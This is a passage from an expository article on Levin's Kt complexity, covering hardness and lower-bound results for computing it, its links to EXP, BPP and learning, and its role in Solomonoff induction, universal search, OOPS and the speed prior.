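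Allender and colleagues proved that R_Kt is complete for EXP under more powerful reductions, those computed by polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a function f that is complete for exponential time to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into n bits. A program can contain the seed and compute f, so every output has low Kt, even though computing f is slow. R_Kt therefore contains none of the outputs, but it contains at least half of all n-bit strings. By an earlier theorem about such generators, small circuits can compute f by querying any test that distinguishes outputs from random strings in this way.

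These circuits may differ for each input length, and there need not be an algorithm that finds them. A fast algorithm for MKtP would thus give every problem in EXP polynomial-size circuits. The time hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a single algorithm for all input lengths.

Allender and colleagues also proved that EXP equals NP with an oracle for R_Kt. In their proof, a nondeterministic machine guesses the circuits and then tests them using an interactive proof, in which a randomised verifier questions two provers. To replace the verifier's coin tosses, the machine guesses a string and uses the oracle to check that its Kt is high. If MKtP were in P, the machine would not need the oracle, and EXP would equal NP. Because P differs from EXP, P would then differ from NP, as most researchers expect. Nobody has ruled out that EXP = NP or that EXP has polynomial-size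 circuits.

One possible way around this obstacle is to find a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that constructs long strings in R_Kt, the set of strings with high Kt, using an oracle for R_Kt. Such an algorithm would show that R_Kt is not in P. If R_Kt were in P, the algorithm could run in polynomial time without the oracle, so its output would have Kt of only O(log n), which is too low for a string in R_Kt.

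For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, such an algorithm exists. It builds a string block by block, trying all continuations of O(log n) bits and using the oracle to choose one that keeps the complexity high. The proof does not carry over to Kt because it relies on symmetry of information to guarantee that a suitable continuation exists. Allender and colleagues leave open whether another method works.

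Cryptography supplies more evidence that MKtP is hard. If one-way functions exist, so do polynomial-time pseudorandom generators. Their outputs have low Kt, so a fast algorithm for MKtP could distinguish them from random strings and break the generators. Goldberg and colleagues also cite a result that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry of information fails on average for pKt, a version of Kt in which programs can read a shared random string.

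### Lower bounds

Oliveira proved in 2019, without any unproved assumption, that computing a randomised version of Kt is hard. In this measure, rKt, the program may toss coins and must print x within t steps with probability at least 2/3. He illustrates what the coin tosses might add with a result nobody had shown for Kt: for every ε > 0, infinitely many primes have rKt of at most n^ε, where n is the prime's length in bits.

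Oliveira proved that no randomised algorithm running in quasi-polynomial time can decide whether rKt is below a given bound, or even approximate rKt roughly. Quasi-polynomial means n raised to a power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

The proof assumes that a fast algorithm for rKt exists and derives a contradiction from two reductions. The first implies that all problems solvable in randomised exponential time have circuits of quasi-polynomial size. The second shows that randomised algorithms with a fast test for rKt can solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory. Applied to a slightly larger memory bound, the second reduction gives a randomised exponential-time algorithm for a problem that provably needs larger circuits than the first reduction allows. For MKtP, the first reduction covers only deterministic exponential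 time, while the second still uses randomness, so no contradiction follows.

Oliveira also shows that if randomised exponential-time algorithms can be made deterministic with a moderate slowdown, Kt is at most a constant multiple of rKt. Researchers widely expect that they can, so the theorem is good evidence, though not proof, that MKtP is hard.

*Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity* (Brandt, 2024) proves a lower bound for MKtP itself. The version revised in August 2025 states that no deterministic algorithm solves MKtP on every instance in O(n) steps. On machines that can simulate any program with only a constant-factor slowdown, such as random-access machines, no deterministic algorithm does so in O(n^2) steps. Both results are unconditional and use a new form of diagonalization.

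Brandt calls this a major step towards showing that MKtP is outside P, but a large gap remains. Ruling out quadratic time does not rule out n^3, and the known algorithm takes exponential time. According to Brandt, the question also avoids some known barriers in complexity theory, which may be more encouraging. These barriers are theorems showing that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle problems such as P versus NP.

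### Compression and the difference between EXP and BPP

*Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2025) connects the hardness of Kt to another property of K, Levin's coding theorem. By this theorem, if a randomised algorithm with prefix-free inputs outputs x with probability at least δ, then K(x) is at most log(1/δ) plus a constant, so strings that are likely to appear have short descriptions. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for Kt, because a deterministic program would have to reproduce what the randomised algorithm does with coin tosses.

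Even a tiny amount of compression is difficult to prove. Suppose that for every n a polynomial-time randomised algorithm prints some particular n-bit string x_n with probability at least 1 - n^(-c), for a fixed constant c. Hu and colleagues prove that EXP ≠ BPP if and only if, for every such algorithm, there are infinitely many n for which Kt(x_n) is below n by an amount that grows faster than log n. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. EXP ≠ BPP is also equivalent to a much stronger bound, namely that for every ε > 0 and infinitely many n, a string that appears with probability δ has Kt of at most (n/δ)^ε.

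Hu and colleagues combine this with the 2005 paper by Allender and colleagues, which implies that EXP ≠ BPP if and only if no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can distinguish strings with Kt at most n^ε from those with Kt at least n - 1. So likely strings are compressible in this sense exactly when Kt is hard to approximate. An earlier theorem by Oliveira gives a similar link. If MKtP were in P, there would be n-bit strings with rKt of order log n but Kt proportional to n, so coin tosses would greatly shorten some descriptions.

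The equivalence also explains why progress on randomised algorithms for Kt has been slow, because proving that they cannot be efficient is equivalent to separating EXP from BPP. Showing that MKtP is not in P could be easier. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for MKtP would imply EXP = BPP, but nobody has derived such an algorithm from EXP = BPP.

Whether MKtP is in P was still unknown as of October 2026. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls this a longstanding open problem and proves that nontrivial deterministic learning algorithms would imply that MKtP is not in P. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include EXP, NP and BPP. On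 3 December, in the same blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that there were still no good approaches to P versus NP.

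## Universal search and Kt in inductive inference

Inductive inference is the prediction of new observations from earlier ones. In the theory that Ray Solomonoff began in 1964, the observations form a string of bits x. A hypothesis is a program whose output begins with x, and the rest of its output is a prediction. After 010101, one program continues the alternation and another prints only zeros. Infinitely many programs fit any finite string, so the prediction depends on how much weight each gets.

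### The universal prior

A prior is a weighting of hypotheses chosen before seeing the data. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a program p the weight 2^(-|p|), which is the probability that fair coin tosses produce it. The prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(-|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. Each program ends with the last bit that the machine reads before it finishes printing x, which makes these programs prefix-free. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). The process behind the data may involve chance, in which case the random outcomes count as further bits of the program.

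Suppose that a program of b bits computes the true probabilities. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the 1980s, Solomonoff (2013) adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Their expected total is less than b · ln √2, or about 0.35b, however long the sequence. For a 100-bit program, that is about 35 over infinitely many predictions. The bound holds because each bad prediction tends to lower the ratio of M(x) to the true probability of x, and that ratio is always at least about 2^(-b).

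No algorithm computes these predictions. If one did, another program could use it to print, at every step, whichever bit the predictor gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the error bound would apply to it. But the predictor would give each correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, which would violate the bound. Solomonoff accepts incomputability as a consequence of what he calls completeness, the ability to discover any describable regularity in the data.

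### Adding running time

One remedy is to divide each weight by the program's running time t. The weight becomes

2^(-|p|) / t = 2^(-(|p| + log t)),

and the exponent now contains the quantity that Kt minimizes. Suppose hypothesis A has 100 bits and reproduces the data in 2^60 steps, while hypothesis B has 130 bits and needs 2^10 steps. By length alone, A gets 2^30 times the weight of B. With running time included, A has weight 2^(-160) and B has 2^(-140), so B is ahead by a factor of 2^20.

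This weight can serve as the prior, which is a claim about which hypotheses are likely to be true, or it can set the order in which a search tries hypotheses. Solomonoff used it as a search order, which reflects only the computing resources available to the searcher.

### Solomonoff's use of Levin's search

In *LevinSearch79*, notes dated January 1979, Solomonoff planned a "thinking machine" that would look for good prediction methods. Its candidates are general techniques, such as linear regression, that assign a probability to a whole body of data. The machine tries them in decreasing order of probability divided by computing time. As in universal search, a candidate with a q-bit description gets at most a fraction 2^(-q) of the total time T, and T doubles after each failed search.

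Solomonoff expected the total to be manageable because he hoped to keep q at around 10, for a slowdown of about 1,000. To do this, he would split the data into smaller problems and arrange them as a training sequence. After each problem, the machine would raise the probabilities of the concepts that had been useful, so that the next method needed only about 10 new bits. If twenty 10-bit steps can replace a single 200-bit step, their slowdown factors add up to about 20,000, compared with 2^200 for the single step.

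The saving depends on finding such steps. Solomonoff listed the design of training sequences and the choice of initial concepts among the plan's "major problems". He also admitted he had not worked out how a method like linear regression could be discovered this way.

His 1980s paper justifies the search order with a theorem about gambling, in which money stands for search time. Several bets offer the same prize, and each has its own price and independent chance of winning. A gambler minimizes expected spending before a win by always taking the bet with the highest chance per dollar. Suppose one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, while another costs $1 and wins one time in ten. Starting with the $1 bet costs $10 on average, and starting with the $10 bet costs $10.50.

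The running-time bound of universal search still holds, with a solution's probability in place of 2^(-|p|). Solomonoff adds that the search is within a factor of 2 of the fastest possible if the probabilities already contain all the searcher's information about the problem. Levin made no such assumption and so obtained only an unspecified constant. Solomonoff warns that his result does not solve most of artificial intelligence, because someone still has to put the relevant knowledge into the probabilities.

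### Graded answers and slow tests

Universal search stops when the verifier accepts an answer, but in prediction problems a method can only be better or worse than others. Solomonoff calls problems of this kind "Gray" in his notes. He scores a method by the total number of bits needed to describe the method and to encode the data using it. For linear regression, the description gives the method's name, the coefficients and the size of the typical error, followed by a code for the individual errors. A shorter total means that the method captures more regularity in the data. Because K is uncomputable, however, a score cannot rule out a shorter description.

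Solomonoff's later answer was to treat induction as optimization under a time limit, where the goal is to find the best method within that limit. The guarantee is weaker but precise. A search with time limit T returns a method that scores at least as well as every method whose program p and running time t, including testing, satisfy |p| + log t ≤ log T.

Testing a method can be slow because the method has to be run on the data. If it takes a thousand steps to predict each of a million bits, one test takes a billion steps and adds about 30 to |p| + log t. In a training sequence, a new method might also have to be tested on all the earlier problems. Solomonoff suggested testing on samples and dropping a candidate as soon as its partial score was too poor. In March 1979 he added that a new method did not have to work well on the early problems, since the machine had already solved them.

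Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, adapts Levin's search to tasks with graded scores and random outcomes. A tolerance level turns the score into a yes-or-no test of whether a policy is good enough, but luck can still affect the result. In one of his examples, an animal has to choose the panel with fewer dots, and a policy of always choosing the left panel would often succeed on a single trial. He therefore adds a term to Kt that reflects how many repetitions are needed to establish, with a given confidence, that the policy is acceptable.

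### Giving useful programs shorter codes

Later work on the factor 2^|p| followed Solomonoff's idea of learning from earlier problems. An early method by Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues raised the probability of every program that had solved a task, but a change that suited one task could slow the search on the next.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes OOPS, a system that permanently stores each successful program so that later programs can call it or copy and edit it. For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one and half on fresh programs, so a misleading earlier solution slows the search by at most about a factor of 2. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, which lets the system improve its own search.

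Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 required a string of k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30, and OOPS found a general solution in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. The other 30 were Towers of Hanoi puzzles, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, OOPS found a program that solves the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. OOPS reused code from the first 30 tasks to change its search probabilities, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

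A speed-up of 1,000 corresponds to about ten bits of program length, the step size Solomonoff had in mind. But the experiment also shows that such gains depend heavily on preparation. Schmidhuber chose an easier family of tasks with a related recursive structure, and his programming language already had instructions for recursion and for the tasks themselves.

Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, build in such knowledge from the start by giving short codes to programs that experts expect to work. They acknowledge that reducing the slowdown requires a more biased, less general language.

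They tried this on 100 satisfiability problems with 250 variables, half of which had no solution. Their language contained only two existing solvers, G2WSAT and Satz-Rand. G2WSAT is fast on satisfiable formulas but never halts on unsatisfiable ones, and its running time varies greatly with its random seed. Satz-Rand handles both kinds but is slower. Satz-Rand had the code 11, and G2WSAT had the codes 01, 001, 0001 and so on, each with a different seed. This gave a third of the time to Satz-Rand, a third to the first seed of G2WSAT and a third to all its other seeds. The combination is never more than 3 times slower than the better solver. Unlike universal search, it also halts on unsatisfiable formulas, but it cannot find any program besides the two solvers it was given.

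### The speed prior

In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed using running time in the prior itself. His speed prior starts from the phases of universal search without the verifier, so that phase i runs each program p for 2^(i-|p|) steps. The prior probability of x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(-i) · Σ 2^(-|p|),

where the outer sum runs over all phases i and the inner sum over the programs that print x in phase i.

*The New AI* gives an equivalent definition of S that uses coin tosses. A machine generates its program at random while running it, under a limit on the number of steps. Whenever it reaches the limit, it tosses a coin and either doubles the limit or stops. Whenever it needs a new program bit, it tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves the limit. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

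Each program bit therefore lowers a program's weight twice, once because the coin has to produce the right bit and once because the limit shrinks. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that a program's weight in S is 2^(-2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor. Hypothesis A now has weight 2^(-260) and B has 2^(-270), so A is ahead again, by a factor of 2^10.

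Filan and colleagues also study the simpler prior with weights 2^(-|p|)/t, called the Kt prior below. Under both priors, strings that no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most about 1/t, and programs much slower than the fastest ones contribute a vanishing share as the data grow. The table shows what Filan and colleagues proved about prediction and computing time, where n is the length of the data.

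| | Speed prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time | O(log n) | O(log n) |
| Data with random outcomes | no useful bound known | extra loss of at most O(√(n log n)) |
| Time to approximate the prior, any string | at most exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| Time to approximate the prior, sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | at most exponential |

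The extra loss is relative to a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1. The bound for random outcomes requires that some polynomial-time algorithm compute the true probabilities up to a constant factor.

The error bounds follow from an argument like Solomonoff's. The Kt prior gives x at least its true probability divided by a polynomial in n, and the logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n. For the speed prior, the proof yields only the square of the true probability, because a program for random data must contain the random outcomes and the prior counts their bits twice. For n fair coin tosses, the resulting bound on the errors grows in proportion to n and is useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that the speed prior does not match the Kt prior on random data, but leave the question open.

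The speed prior is easier to compute because long programs have little weight in it. After k phases, the remaining programs add at most 2^(-k). For the Kt prior, the known bound on this remainder is about 2/k, so the algorithm may need exponentially many phases, each about twice as long as the one before. Neither prior can be approximated within a fixed percentage in polynomial time on all strings. The proof again uses a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would the program for this sequence, and the predictor could make only about log n errors on the first n bits, which contradicts its being wrong on every bit.

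### What a time penalty assumes

A time penalty makes the prior computable without a fixed time limit. Filan and colleagues compare the Kt prior with a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that predicts in polynomial time but requires the user to choose a polynomial in advance. Vovk's method can fail on data that take longer to compute than this polynomial allows, whereas the error bound for the Kt prior holds for every polynomial.

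Solomonoff assumes only that the probabilities behind the data are computable. *The New AI* assumes that a machine computes the data deterministically, which it calls a "stronger and more radical" assumption than Solomonoff's. It argues that such a machine would plausibly have limited resources, so data that take a lot of resources to compute should be unlikely.

The penalty may do little harm to a single slow hypothesis. Hypothesis A starts 20 bits behind B under the Kt prior, but one observation that contradicts B eliminates B. The penalty does more harm when the running time grows quickly with the data. If a short program takes 2^n steps to print the first n bits, log t is n, so the penalty is about as large as the length added to a program by storing all n bits. The Kt prior then gives the true program little advantage over one that stores the past bits and continues arbitrarily. Predictions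 from the universal prior would converge to the correct ones, although no algorithm can compute them.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that every prior contains inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, so no prior is truly universal. On this view, the universal prior is not a neutral standard from which time penalties depart. That seems right, but it does not show that processes requiring little computation are more common than those requiring a lot. A predictor's own lack of time is a good reason to try fast hypotheses first, as Solomonoff did, but it is not evidence that those hypotheses are true.

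### Efficient prediction and learning

The October 2026 survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* examines when a version of Solomonoff's method can run in polynomial time. It presents a theorem by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima about data from a short randomised program that runs within a known time t. The theorem assumes that a fast randomised algorithm can produce, for every string x, a number that is at least K(x) and at most the time-bounded K^t(x) plus O(log n). Under this assumption, another fast algorithm can predict the next block of data with nearly the correct probabilities at most positions, once the sequence is long enough. The assumption would rule out one-way functions, so anyone who believes that secure cryptography exists should expect it to be false.

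The survey's theorem that nontrivial deterministic learning would put MKtP outside P concerns a different kind of learning. A deterministic learner can query an unknown yes-or-no function on any n-bit input and must output a hypothesis that is wrong on at most 49.9% of inputs. Querying every input takes roughly 2^n steps, and a nontrivial learner is faster than this by more than any polynomial factor. The theorem assumes such a learner exists for functions with polynomial-size circuits.

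The proof supposes that MKtP is in P. Then the function that is 1 exactly when its n-bit input has Kt of at least n - log n has polynomial-size circuits. The proof runs the learner and answers 0 to every query. If the learner ever queried a string with high Kt, a short program could find the first such string by simulating the learner and testing the Kt of each query. The program would run in well under 2^n steps, so the string would have low Kt, which is a contradiction. The learner therefore queries only strings with low Kt, for which 0 is the correct answer, so it must output the same hypothesis for this function as for the function that is 0 everywhere. But the two functions differ on almost all inputs, so no hypothesis can be wrong on at most 49.9% of inputs for both.

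If a fast algorithm for MKtP always yielded such a learner, it would follow that MKtP is outside P. A fast algorithm for rKt, the randomised version of Kt, does yield a randomised learner, and the survey uses this to derive Oliveira's lower bound. But the known construction needs random choices, and the survey lists a deterministic version as an open problem.
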